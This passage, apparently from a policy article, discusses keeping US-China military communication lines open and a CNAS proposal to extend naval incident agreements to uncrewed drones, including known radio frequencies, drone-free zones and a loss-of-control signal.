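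The line also has to stay open when relations are bad. In early 2024 CNAS reported that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, despite recent progress at the highest levels. China seemed to treat such links as a reward for good behaviour, which makes them least available when they are most needed. The tone of messages matters too. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. A State Department adviser thought this reply gratuitously insulting, and Moscow answered that it was not satisfied.

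**An agreement on drone incidents.** The 1972 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. That rule would be even more valuable between automated fleets, because a targeting radar pointed at a ship could trigger its defences. The accord made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies fewer and less severe, but Soviet warships were still bumping American ones in the 1980s.

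Existing rules fit uncrewed craft badly. Some require a lookout around the clock, which a ship without a crew can't provide, as Breaking Defense reported. CNAS proposes extending existing agreements. Under its proposal, uncrewed craft would use known radio frequencies and keep a safe distance from other aircraft, neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors, and no uncrewed craft would carry nuclear weapons. CNAS also suggests zones closed to armed drones and a signal to show that operators have lost control of a craft.

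A rival can observe a drone's position, markings and broadcasts, but not whether a person or a program is flying it or what would make it shoot. An agreement about who flies a drone or when it may shoot would therefore mostly produce suspicion. A zone without armed drones is easier to check and may work even when relations break down. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border. When their troops clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Some died, but probably fewer than if they had used guns.

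Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet shown any sign of having accepted these proposals. The CNAS proposal would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, which should make them easier to accept. But a navy that suspended them during a crisis would seem to be preparing to attack. Negotiators could require a few days' notice to give the other side time to ask why.
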